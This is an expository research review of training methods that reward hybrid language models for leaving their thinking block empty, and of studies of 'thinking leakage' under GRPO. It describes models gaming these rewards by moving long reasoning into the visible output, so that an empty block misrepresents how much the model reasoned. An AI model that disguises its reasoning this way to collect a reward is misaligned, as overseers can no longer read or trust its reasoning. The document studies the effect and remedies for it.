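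The flat curves also suggest a simpler explanation than a preference. GRPO can only reinforce a format that appears among the sampled responses, and here it sampled just five per question. The hard format also allowed no space or line break between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag, unlike the strict reward in the main experiment. If the models almost never produced that exact sequence by chance, and already earned the full reward for ending with a box, training would not have pushed them towards it.

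### A looser and a tighter KL penalty

Sanyal and colleagues also trained with the composite reward at two strengths of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 the model moved far from its starting point, reached a high reward and wrote short answer-only responses. At β = 0.3 it stayed closer to its starting point and got a lower reward. The formula for the two-option example predicts a difference in this direction. Both penalties are weaker than they look, and closer together, because total rewards here range from −9 to 6 and this version of GRPO does not rescale them. A β of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.02 with rewards between 0 and 1.

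In one run, the change happened around step 600, when the KL divergence jumped, the reward rose sharply and the responses became much shorter. The paper attributes the rise in reward to the format reward rather than to better answers, because composite training usually ended with lower accuracy.

If that is right, a response with a proper thinking block already earned the full format reward, so switching to an answer block alone could not have raised that reward much. The reward could surge only if many responses before step 600 were failing the format rule. The model may therefore have moved from badly formed output to the simplest well-formed output, without ever having reasoned consistently in the block. Its starting point would then be very different from that of a reasoning model that already uses its block on every question.

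### Paying a model to skip its thinking

Several projects try to make hybrid models think less by training them to decide whether a question needs a thinking block. They give a correct answer a higher reward if the model skipped the block. The training program usually checks this by testing whether the block is empty, so a correct answer to 17 × 24 would get the higher reward even if the model had moved its arithmetic into the visible output.

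AutoThink, the method that Tu, Lin and colleagues, in *Learning When to Think*, developed, pays the following rewards.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a thinking block | 1 | 0 |
| With an empty block | 2 | −1 |

A model that is right with probability p earns an average reward of p when it thinks in the block. If it leaves the block empty and is right with probability q, it earns an average of 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. Tu and colleagues' main test model, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved 83.1% of problems in the MATH benchmark with its usual thinking and 70.4% when the prompt closed its thinking block in advance. Its average rewards would be 0.83 with the block and 1.11 without it. On AIME 2024 the accuracies were 27.5% and 15.8%, so the rewards would be 0.28 and −0.53. The scheme therefore favours skipping the block on easy questions and using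 it on hard ones, as intended.

Relocation upsets this balance because a model that moves its full reasoning into the visible output may keep its accuracy, so that q = p. Leaving the block empty then raises its average reward by 2p − 1, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. At 80% accuracy, the average reward would rise from 0.8 to 1.4.

The model first has to produce some responses with an empty block. Tu and colleagues used a prompt that opens the block and writes an ellipsis in it, after which the model sometimes closes the block immediately and sometimes reasons at length. With the rewards in the table alone, training soon collapsed into always thinking, probably because thinking earned more on average. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.6% with thinking and 37.5% without it, which gives rewards of 0.49 and 0.13. When the researchers added a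 mild reward for brevity, training collapsed into never thinking instead. They solved the problem by reducing the reward for whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch. For example, if 80% of the responses use the block, a correct response that uses it earns 0.4 instead of 1.

Two more training stages followed, one with the plain rewards and one that favoured shorter correct responses. The final model averaged 51.7% accuracy and used about half as many tokens as the original. But Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can bypass the separation by reasoning after the closing think tag, and that words typical of reasoning still appear in responses with an empty block.

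Their results are stronger evidence than those words. They ran the trained model both with its thinking block closed in advance and with the normal prompt. The table shows this comparison before and after training. The text inside the closed block differed slightly between the "before" and "after" runs.

| | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
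| Before training, normal prompt | 48.6% | 10,633 | 27.5% | 17,322 |
| Before training, block closed | 37.5% | 2,528 | 15.8% | 5,793 |
| After training, normal prompt | 52.1% | 5,408 | 35.0% | 9,862 |
| After training, block closed | 50.9% | 4,722 | 32.7% | 8,668 |

Before training, closing the thinking block lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points and its token count by three quarters. After training, closing the block lowered accuracy by about 1 point and the token count by an eighth. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote an average of 8,668 tokens after a block that was already closed, nearly as many as it used with the block open. These token counts suggest that the model moved its reasoning out of the block, whereas Tu and colleagues take the smaller drops as a sign that it learned to compress its reasoning internally.

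Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, show a typical response from an AutoThink model to a competition problem about a woman who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The model's first token closes the thinking block, so the response counts as non-thinking. The model then reasons at length, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes a second closing tag, and gives the correct answer of 204 minutes. In training, this response would have earned 2 points, whereas a correct response that counted as thinking would have earned 1.

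Gan and colleagues also measured response lengths after the first stage of AutoThink. On AIME 2024, responses with an empty block averaged 10,845 tokens and those with a full block averaged 11,976. The label "non-thinking" was by then almost useless for judging how much the model reasoned.

### Limits on non-thinking responses

One remedy is to limit the length of responses that follow an empty thinking block. AdaptThink (Zhang et al., 2025) applies the same limit to every question, but Gan et al. object that questions differ too much for this. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, a model could write 600 tokens of needless deliberation on an easy question without exceeding it, while a solution to a hard problem might need 1,200 tokens even without deliberation.

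Their own method, TNT, sets a separate token limit for each question. The model generates a group of responses, some with a full thinking block and some with an empty one. TNT counts the tokens after the closing tag in each full-block response, where a reasoning model normally writes a clean solution. The limit for the empty-block responses is twice the average of those counts, or 1,000 tokens if no response in the group used the block. If the clean solutions were 300, 400 and 500 tokens long, the limit would be 800.

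The rewards are the same as AutoThink's up to the limit. Beyond it, a response with an empty thinking block scores −2 even if its answer is correct. A response with a full block never scores below 0, so moving a long chain of reasoning into the visible output can't increase the model's reward at any level of accuracy. The model can still gain by moving a short chain. In the example, it could add 350 tokens of deliberation to a 400-token solution and keep its bonus.

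Gan and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics benchmarks, starting each method from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that AutoThink used. Thinkless, by Fang and colleagues, has no such limit, but it first fine-tunes the model on about two million examples to teach it the two styles of response.

| Method | Limit on empty-block responses | Average tokens, empty block | Average tokens, full block | Empty blocks on AIME 2024 | Average accuracy |
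|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, stage 1 | None | 5,876 | 9,712 | 22.8% | 34.5% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | None, but a mild reward for brevity | 2,570 | 7,413 | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| AdaptThink | Same for every question | 2,281 | 9,104 | 44.2% | 36.1% |
| TNT | Set for each question | 837 | 6,736 | 1.7% | 41.0% |
| Thinkless | None, but prior fine-tuning | 402 | 8,761 | 0% | 36.1% |

As a second measure, Gan and colleagues calculated the share of empty-block responses that contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". AutoThink had the highest share, followed by AdaptThink. TNT stayed below 10% on every benchmark, and only Thinkless had a lower share. When they removed the part of the TNT reward that enforces the limit, long reasoning returned to the visible output.

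That last result is the most convincing because it comes from changing one part of a single method. The comparison between methods is weaker evidence because AdaptThink left the block empty for 44% of its AIME 2024 responses and TNT for under 2%, so the averages cover different questions. TNT's short responses may be short partly because it skips thinking only where a short solution is enough. The word count is also a rough measure of exploration and self-correction, since a model can do both without writing "wait".

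These studies also define reasoning more narrowly than the term "relocation" implies. Gan and colleagues count only exploration and self-checking as thinking, and regard a tidy step-by-step solution in the visible output as legitimate. Yet an 837-token solution after an empty block is still written reasoning outside the block. TNT makes relocated reasoning shorter and neater, and makes relocation rare on hard questions, but it doesn't return the reasoning on easy questions to the block. Someone who reads only the block can't tell a genuine non-thinking response from a disguised thinking response.

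TNT's limit also depends on the model keeping reasoning out of its visible solutions when it uses the thinking block. The reward for those responses does not depend on length and contains nothing to prevent the model from also reasoning in the visible output after a full block. If that happened, the average would rise, and so would the limit. Gan and colleagues' measurements do not suggest that it did.

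Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, return to a fixed limit and combine it with a much smaller bonus. During training, a response with an empty block can have at most 4,096 tokens and one with a full block 16,384. A correct response with an empty block earns 1.05. A correct response with a full block earns 1 + 0.05λ, where

λ = exp(−Tα/τ)

Here T is the length of the response, τ is the average length of a reference model's responses to the same question, and α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. The method also subtracts α from every reward, which doesn't affect the choice between the two modes. If the reference model solves a question 80% of the time, α = 0.72, and a response of average length gets a reward of about 1.024. Moving the same reasoning out of the block would raise the reward by 0.026, compared with a full point in AutoThink.

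The loophole still exists in principle, because the bonus for an empty block does not shrink with length. A response with 4,000 tokens of visible reasoning would earn the same bonus as one with 40. The trained model made little use of this. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified grade-school problems, it left the block empty 40% of the time, and those responses averaged 538 tokens. On olympiad problems, it left the block empty 15% of the time, and those responses averaged 1,086 tokens. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it used the block every time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from the effects of the small bonus or of λ, which lets the model earn part of the bonus by thinking more briefly inside the block.

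Shim and colleagues also tested AdaptThink and found much the same behaviour as Gan and colleagues. On AIME 2024, it left the block empty in 48% of its responses, and those responses averaged 3,227 tokens. The two studies disagree about the length of Thinkless's non-thinking responses. On Minerva, a set of university science problems, Gan and colleagues put it at 372 tokens and Shim and colleagues at 6,487. Thinkless marks its modes with its own special tokens instead of an empty block, so the studies may have sorted its responses differently. Until someone explains the difference, Thinkless's low figure in the table deserves less trust than the others.

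### Outcome rewards without a bonus

These experiments all show that models respond to how a program detects thinking. When the program only checks whether the thinking block is empty, and the bonus for leaving it empty is large, models move their reasoning into the visible response, where it gets more reward. A penalty on long visible reasoning largely stops this. The results can be explained without assuming that models tend to abandon the thinking block when skipping it brings no extra reward.

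Reasoning models may not skip the thinking block on their own. The starting model in Gan and colleagues' comparison never left its block empty on any of the five benchmarks. An outcome reward can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't produce, so AutoThink, AdaptThink and When2Think have to create empty blocks artificially. AutoThink uses the ellipsis prompt, and the other two use a separate sampling rule that starts half of the training responses with an empty block.

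The closest thing to an outcome-only experiment is a version of AdaptThink with its bonus for skipping the thinking block set to zero. The sampling rule still forced half of the responses to skip the block, and the limit on response length still applied. Gan and colleagues found that the resulting model left the block empty in 11% of responses on AIME 2024 and 41% on olympiad problems, up from zero. Those responses were long, averaging 3,246 tokens over the five benchmarks and 5,468 on AIME 2024. So once a model has been trained on enough responses with empty blocks, an outcome reward without a bonus can apparently preserve or even strengthen relocation. The length limit may have contributed, since the starting model averaged nearly 17,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and training may have cut off some of its long responses.

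Without forced practice, reinforcement learning seems to strengthen a model's habit of using the thinking block, though the evidence is weak. DeepScaleR is the same 1.5-billion-parameter model after further reinforcement learning to make it more accurate at mathematics. Tu and colleagues found that the ellipsis prompt cut the original model's average response length by 30%, largely because the model often closed the block at once, but cut DeepScaleR's by only 5%. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, also trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, left the block empty in only about 0.5% of responses to that prompt. These results fit what one would expect from the analysis of equally rewarded outcomes for a model that already tends to use the block. However, response length is an indirect measure, and there is no figure for Skywork before its training.

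A rare behaviour can become common if the reward favours it. When Tu and colleagues trained the Skywork model with AutoThink's bonus and batch correction, nearly all its early responses used the thinking block, but the share of empty blocks rose sharply between steps 100 and 200.

The models in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments had no such habit, which may be why they stopped using the thinking block under a reward that treated both formats alike. The result is therefore better evidence about teaching a new format than about whether an established reasoning model would stop using its block. To test that, someone would have to train a reasoning model on an outcome reward alone, with no forced empty blocks, and record throughout the run how often the block is empty and whether the visible output then contains the working.

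## Experiments that train a model with its thinking block closed

Researchers often train hybrid models with reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode, which produces shorter answers. The chat template supplies an empty, closed thinking block, so any reasoning the model writes must appear in the visible output. The GRPO reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. This setup tests whether reasoning returns outside a closed block, but not whether a model would stop reasoning inside an open one, because the template has already closed the block.

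The setup also has no bonus for skipping the block, unlike AutoThink and similar methods, so the model gains nothing by disguising its reasoning. In two studies from autumn 2026, researchers trained models this way and then intervened on their internals. Zhu and colleagues studied Qwen3, and Liu and Honavar (2026) conducted a broader audit in *Thinking Leakage*. Both groups conclude that much of the improvement comes from thinking leakage, the return of thinking-mode behaviour while the block is closed.

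### Longer answers after an empty block

Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 on mathematics problems for 67 steps. At each step, the model answered 256 questions five times each, earning +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with the thinking block still closed and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of reflection words per response rose from 1.3 to 13.0. Reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "let me check", usually mean the model is questioning or revising its work.

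The visible output already contained reasoning before training began, since a response of 2,700 tokens includes a good deal of working. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also reports reflection words in the non-thinking responses of released Qwen3 models. Training therefore lengthened reasoning that was already outside the thinking block and made it more like the exploratory reasoning that Qwen3 normally writes inside the block.

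The reasoning returned only partially. In thinking mode, the original models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words per response, or about 7 reflection words per thousand tokens, and the 8B model scored 0.74. The 8B model's non-thinking responses contained 0.5 reflection words per thousand tokens before training and 1.8 after it.

Liu and Honavar found similar changes with longer GRPO training, of up to 500 steps. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from a different family. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 120 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table compares each model before training with its best GRPO checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), both with the thinking block closed. The marker words are a broader set than Zhu and colleagues' reflection words and include "perhaps",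 "suppose" and "hence".

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Marker words per 1,000 tokens | Responses stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 → 0.472 | 4,268 → 9,293 | 3.1 → 11.9 | 7.9% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.160 → 0.445 | 4,069 → 8,912 | 3.2 → 10.7 | 7.8% → 1.6% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 0.180 → 0.436 | 10,268 → 8,812 | 3.8 → 7.3 | 31.7% → 1.6% |

MiniCPM's responses became shorter. Before training, nearly a third of them got stuck repeating the same text, which inflated the average length, and GRPO almost eliminated this repetition. Some of MiniCPM's improvement may therefore come from finishing its answers. The rise in marker words still suggests more exploration, which would not be visible from response length alone.

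A third experiment shows the same growth in a model that isn't a Qwen3 hybrid. In *TACLer*, Lai and Nissim (2026) started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that AutoThink also used. Their prompt put the sentence "Okay, I think I can solve it directly." in the thinking block and then closed the block. After 280 steps of GRPO with an outcome reward and no KL penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 with the block closed rose from 14.8% to 32.1%, and average response length rose from 4,689 to 8,380 tokens.

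The original version of that model scored only 27.7% in thinking mode, using 12,306 tokens. Training with the block closed therefore raised its accuracy above that score, which did not happen in either study of thinking leakage. This shows that a model's original thinking-mode accuracy is not always an upper limit, at least for a small model with room to improve. Lai and Nissim did not examine the model's internals, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement was new skill.

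Two other results from the same work suggest that visible reasoning does not have to get longer. When Lai and Nissim trained the model in both modes for the same number of steps, its closed-block responses on AIME 2024 averaged 5,882 tokens instead of 8,380, though its accuracy was also lower, at 25.6%. They also tested DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained with its block open. With the block closed, it was more accurate and wrote shorter responses than the model it was trained from.

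### Two measures of thinking-like behaviour

Longer responses could simply be more thorough solutions, so Zhu and colleagues also measured how closely each model's behaviour resembled the original model's thinking mode. Their think win rate uses the original model as a judge. For a response y, the judge computes how probable each token would be in two situations: after a prompt that opens a thinking block (T) and after one that supplies an empty, closed block (N). With π₀ for the original model and |y| for the number of tokens, the score is

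s(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log π₀(yₜ | T, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | N, earlier tokens)]

A positive score means the text would be more natural inside a thinking block than after a closed one. The think win rate is the probability that a random response from the trained model scores higher than a random one from the original model in non-thinking mode. The original model's non-thinking responses therefore have a win rate of 50%, while text from its thinking blocks has a win rate of 100%.

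The second measure concerns activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Zhu and colleagues took a fixed set of the original model's non-thinking responses and had the original model read them after both prompts. The difference between its average activations at the middle layer gives a think direction, v. They then had the trained model read the same text after the closed-block prompt and computed δ, the difference between its average activation and the original model's. The thinking activation shift is

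α = ⟨δ, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

which is 0 if training has not moved the model along the think direction and 1 if it has moved it as far as opening the block would. Because every model reads identical text, the shift can't simply reflect the trained model's longer responses.

| After training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
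| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate | 84% | 86% | 94% |
| Thinking activation shift | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The activation shift of 0.56 suggests that training moved Qwen3-8B a little over halfway back to thinking mode. The 94% win rate doesn't measure how far the model moved, because it counts how often one response outscores another and ignores the margin. A small but consistent change can therefore produce a high win rate. Training also moved the activations about as far in directions unrelated to v (0.58 times v's length), so the model changed in other ways too.

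Liu and Honavar compared Qwen3-8B's thinking and non-thinking modes over 500 GRPO steps. The model's average activation in non-thinking mode moved a distance equal to 66% of the original gap between the modes, compared with only 10% in thinking mode. The non-thinking mode had therefore moved towards the thinking mode, which stayed fairly stable.

They also checked whether the models were instead moving towards the tidy solution that a thinking model writes after its thinking block. Averaged over all checkpoints, the models moved almost no distance in that direction. Only movement towards the thinking mode as a whole, which includes the exploratory reasoning, correlated closely with accuracy.

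### Stray closing tags

To see where training was heading, Zhu and colleagues amplified the changes it had made to Qwen3-8B's weights after 15 and 67 steps. If training had changed the weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, they ran the model with weights W₀ + cΔW for some c greater than 1, without training it further.

| Change after 67 steps, multiplied by | Accuracy | Tokens | Responses with a closing think tag | Activation shift |
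|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 0% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 41% | 1.55 |

Responses in non-thinking mode don't need a closing tag, because the template has already closed the block and the reward doesn't depend on the tag. The original model wrote no closing tags in 1,260 non-thinking responses. Across all the scaled models, 443 of 2,520 responses contained a closing tag, never more than one, and none contained an opening tag.

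The tags also appeared about where the original model puts them in thinking mode, at a median of 91% of the way through the response compared with 92%. After the tag, the models most often wrote "To solve the problem, we are given", which is also how the original model most often begins its final answer after thinking. In effect, these models reasoned in the visible output, wrote a closing tag for a block they had not opened, and then wrote a separate answer.

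The tags are the most specific evidence that the models were reusing thinking-mode behaviour, because learning to solve problems more carefully would not by itself explain them. However, they appeared only when the researchers scaled the weight change, so they show more about the direction of training than about the trained model itself. Gan and colleagues describe a very similar AutoThink response, with a second closing tag after long visible reasoning, but AutoThink's training gave a bonus for an empty thinking block.

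Accuracy peaked at 0.72, just below the original model's 0.74 in thinking mode. With only two attempts at each problem, this difference is well within the noise. Zhu and colleagues also chose the scaling factors using the same 90 problems. Scaling brought the model close to its thinking-mode accuracy, but the results don't rule out a true accuracy slightly above it. At larger factors, accuracy fell and many responses hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

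### Exchanging activations between models

Accuracy and thinking-like behaviour rise together in these results. To test whether one depends on the other, Zhu and colleagues swapped part of the activations between the original and trained versions of Qwen3-8B.

They first used training questions, not the test problems, to find eight directions at each layer that distinguish the original model's two modes. These directions form the think subspace. While the trained model generated a response, the original model processed the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the part of the trained model's activations in this subspace with the original model's and left the rest unchanged. They also did the reverse, inserting the trained model's values into the original.

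They ran two controls, one exchanging the eight directions in which the activations vary most overall and the other exchanging eight random directions. Without any exchange, the trained model scored 0.411 and the original 0.189, a gain of 0.222.

| Directions exchanged | Trained model with original values | Share of gain removed | Original model with trained values | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
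| Think subspace | 0.244 | 75% | 0.300 | 50% |
| Greatest overall variation | 0.361 | 22% | 0.244 | 25% |
| Random | 0.417 | −3% | 0.211 | 10% |

Restoring the original values also cut the trained model's responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens and their reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9. A random set of eight directions had little effect, as expected, because the activations have 4,096 dimensions. The directions of greatest variation are a harder test. Zhu and colleagues decided before seeing any AIME results that removing the gain would be their main comparison with this control.

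The percentages are imprecise. If the 180 attempts in each condition are treated as independent, the standard error of the 75% figure is about 18 percentage points. The think subspace lowered accuracy by 0.117 more than the directions of greatest variation did, which is about 2.4 standard errors. For the reverse exchange, the difference was 0.056, or about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the trained model depends on this subspace and weaker evidence that the subspace can transfer the improvement to the original model.

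### The heads that read the empty block

Zhu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that keep the model in non-thinking mode. The empty block consists of four tokens at the end of the prompt. Later tokens can receive information about them only through attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. About 90% of the heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven in each model give it 10% or more.

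When the researchers stopped all of Qwen3-8B's heads from attending to the block while the model processed a fixed response, its activation shift rose from 0 to 1.11, slightly above the level of thinking mode. Stopping only the 5% of heads that attend to the block most raised the shift to 0.78, compared with 0.03 for a random 5%. So a small set of heads carries most of the information that the block is closed.

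Reinforcement learning seems to act through some of the same heads. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with that of the same head in the trained model. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the output of a single head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the activation shift caused by training. This head gives about a quarter of its attention to the empty block, the second-largest share of any head in the model. In each of the three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% of heads that attend most to the block.

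These tests measured activations on existing text, not accuracy, so they don't show how much of the improvement passes through the heads. The individual effects also overlap. In Qwen3-8B, they add up to 2.5 times the total shift, so 44% is not a share of the total. The tests also don't show whether the trained heads attend less to the block or pass on different information about it. But they do suggest that closing the block becomes less effective because training weakens the influence of the four tokens on what the model does next, even though they are still in the prompt.

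### Why a reward for correct answers favours thinking-like responses

An outcome reward depends only on correctness, so it can push a model towards responses that resemble thinking mode only if that resemblance is linked to correctness. To look for this link, Zhu and colleagues had the original Qwen3-8B answer 256 training questions 20 times each with its thinking block closed. They divided the responses into groups of five, as in training, and computed each response's GRPO advantage. The win rates in the table compare each set of responses with all the sampled responses, so a typical response has a win rate of 50%.

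| Correct responses in the group | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Win rate, correct | Win rate, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5% | 38.0% |

Responses with larger advantages are more thinking-like, mostly because their questions are harder. A response gets a large advantage when it is the only correct one in its group, which tends to happen on harder questions. The model writes more thinking-like responses to hard questions whether or not it gets them right. GRPO compares responses to the same question, and the advantages in each group add up to zero, so differences between questions largely cancel out.

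The comparison within each row is therefore more relevant. In every row, correct responses have a higher win rate than wrong ones, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points. On average, a group's correct responses rank 3.0 percentile points above its wrong ones. This preference is small, but it could still have a large effect, as in the two-option example, because the KL penalty was weak in Zhu and colleagues' training and absent from Liu and Honavar's.

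To check that this preference pushes the weights towards thinking mode, the researchers computed a single gradient step from these responses and measured how it changed the activation shift.

| Weighting of the responses | Change in activation shift |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Only the positive advantages | +0.0072 |
| Only the negative advantages | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
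| Every response reinforced equally | +0.0006 |

The shuffled control uses the same responses and advantages but shuffles the advantages among the responses, so they no longer depend on correctness. The model then doesn't move towards thinking mode, which means the movement doesn't come merely from training the model on its own text. A single shuffle can't show how much the control would vary by chance, but the change under GRPO is more than three times as large as the change in the control and has the opposite sign.

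Penalising wrong responses was enough to move the model towards thinking mode. This may help explain an earlier finding. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen3-4B and another model on wrong responses alone consistently improved them and often matched GRPO. According to Liu and Honavar, the paper treats the improvement in Qwen3-4B's non-thinking mode as a sign that training had unlocked latent reasoning. They object that a user could already reach that reasoning by switching thinking mode on.

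### Steering and the leakage ratio

Liu and Honavar studied how much of the improvement depends on thinking leakage. They examined three training methods, all with the block closed, and only GRPO used an outcome reward. Supervised fine-tuning directly trained the models to write their reasoning after a closed block by having them imitate reasoning from another dataset.

The third method, on-policy self-distillation, trains a model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given a reference solution. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* found that the solution barely changed the copy's predictions. The copy ran in thinking mode, and most of the method's effect came from transferring that mode's behaviour to the trained model.

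Liu and Honavar's leakage direction is the difference between the original model's average layer-20 activations in thinking and non-thinking responses. They steer a model by adding this vector to its activations during generation. Steering the original Qwen3-8B with twice this vector raised its accuracy from 0.178 to 0.451 without any training. Across the three models, the largest gain from steering was 92% to 110% of the gain at the best trained checkpoint.

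That comparison overstates how similar steering is to training, because the best steering results required moving the model much further than training had. Liu and Honavar estimated that if the original Qwen3-8B were steered only as far as 500 steps of GRPO had moved it, the gain would be 0.095, about a third of the 0.294 gained in training.

Counter-steering runs the test in reverse. It measures how far a trained model has drifted along the leakage direction and subtracts that amount from its activations during generation. If the improvement depends on the drift, accuracy should fall back towards its original level. The total gain then splits into two parts:

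(trained − original) = (trained − counter-steered) + (counter-steered − original)

The leakage ratio is the part that counter-steering removes, divided by the total gain. For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, the original accuracy was 0.178, the trained accuracy 0.472 and the counter-steered accuracy 0.349:

λ = (0.472 − 0.349) / (0.472 − 0.178) = 0.123 / 0.294 ≈ 0.42

So 42% of the improvement depended on the drift, and 0.171 of accuracy remained. The next table lists all nine checkpoints that clearly improved and moved towards thinking mode. The number after each method is the training step.

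| Checkpoint | Trained accuracy | Counter-steered accuracy | Leakage ratio | Repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO 200 | 0.447 | 0.315 | 49% | 4.3% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO 500 | 0.472 | 0.349 | 42% | 2.2% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning 50 | 0.417 | 0.267 | 63% | 2.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation 25 | 0.331 | 0.210 | 79% | 4.8% → 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO 200 | 0.414 | 0.284 | 51% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
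| Qwen3-4B, GRPO 450 | 0.445 | 0.312 | 47% | 1.6% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning 75 | 0.408 | 0.261 | 59% | 1.3% → 19.3% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO 200 | 0.304 | 0.243 | 49% | 9.8% → 25.2% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO 500 | 0.436 | 0.304 | 52% | 1.6% → 6.6% |

The ratios run from 42% to 79%, but the six GRPO checkpoints, which are the relevant ones for outcome rewards, all lie between 42% and 52%. The 79% for self-distillation is due more to a small total gain than to unusually large leakage, because counter-steering lowered accuracy by 0.121, almost exactly as much as it did for the best GRPO checkpoint.

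Counter-steering also damages responses directly. In the self-distilled model, it raised the share of repetitive responses by 23 percentage points. If those responses would otherwise have been right as often as the average, repetition would explain about 0.08 of the 0.121 loss. The true figure is probably smaller, because repetition mostly affects questions on which the original model also repeated itself. Across the aligned checkpoints as a whole, Liu and Honavar found that 91% of the loss remained among responses that ended normally. They still acknowledge that some of the loss comes from disruption rather than leakage.

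Two MiniCPM checkpoints are evidence against the idea that any intervention would lower accuracy. Fine-tuning had reduced the model's accuracy from 0.180 to 0.162, self-distillation had reduced it to 0.068, and both had moved the model away from thinking mode. Undoing that drift raised accuracy to 0.179 and 0.085, respectively. The increases are small, but general damage to the model would have lowered accuracy.

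Liu and Honavar also subtracted each GRPO model's drift along two other directions, a random one and the one that leads towards the tidy solutions written after thinking. Accuracy hardly changed, but only one of these control tests, the removal of MiniCPM's drift towards tidy solutions, subtracted enough to be informative. The Qwen models had barely drifted in either direction. MiniCPM's drift towards tidy solutions was about half as large as its drift along the leakage direction. Removing it left accuracy at 0.451, compared with 0.436 before, whereas removing the leakage drift lowered accuracy to 0.304.

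### How the two designs compare

For Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, Zhu and colleagues' intervention removed 75% of the improvement, and Liu and Honavar's removed 42% at their final checkpoint. The interventions differ, so the two percentages measure different quantities.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Liu and Honavar |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to find the difference between modes | The same responses after both prompts | Separate responses written in each mode |
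| What they changed | Eight directions at each of 35 layers | One direction at layer 20 |
| How they changed it | Replaced each token's values with the original model's | Subtracted the same average drift at every token |
| Attempts per test condition | 180 | 1,920 |

Zhu and colleagues' method is more specific because both models process identical tokens, so each replacement value is one the original model would have produced at that point. Liu and Honavar's direction comes from different texts, so it also reflects differences in wording between the two modes. However, their estimates are much less noisy and cover another model family and other training methods.

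In both studies, the result depends on how many directions the researchers include. When Zhu and colleagues exchanged only their single think direction, they removed 22% of the gain instead of 75%. The layer also matters. Steering Qwen3-8B by one length of the leakage vector raised its accuracy to 0.335 at layer 20, but only to 0.233 at layer 16 and 0.224 at layer 24. A leakage ratio is therefore the share of a gain that depends on one chosen component at one chosen layer, not a fixed property of the trained model.

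The estimated share of the gain due to leakage also depends on which model is steered. For the four Qwen GRPO checkpoints, counter-steering the trained model gives an estimate of 42% to 51%, while steering the original model by the same distance gives 28% to 32%. Liu and Honavar describe the two methods as agreeing because their results differ by an average of only 2.6 points of accuracy across all 15 checkpoints, but the difference is considerable as a share of the gain. The same movement towards thinking mode seems to raise accuracy more in a trained model, perhaps because training also improved how the model uses its longer reasoning.

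### Old reasoning or new reasoning

The interventions show that a substantial part of the improvement depends on activations that distinguish thinking mode from non-thinking mode, but some of that part could still come from new reasoning. If training taught a model a new way to check its work, using it would involve longer, more exploratory text, which would probably move the activations toward thinking mode. Counter-steering would then suppress the new skill along with the old reasoning, and the leakage ratio would include both.

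The 58% of Qwen3-8B's gain that survived counter-steering may include new skill, leakage that a single direction doesn't capture, or both. To check for missed leakage, Liu and Honavar subtracted the whole average drift at layer 20. Accuracy fell to 0.325, a little below the 0.349 from counter-steering, so other average changes at that layer mattered little. Leakage could still come from changes at other layers or changes that vary from token to token.

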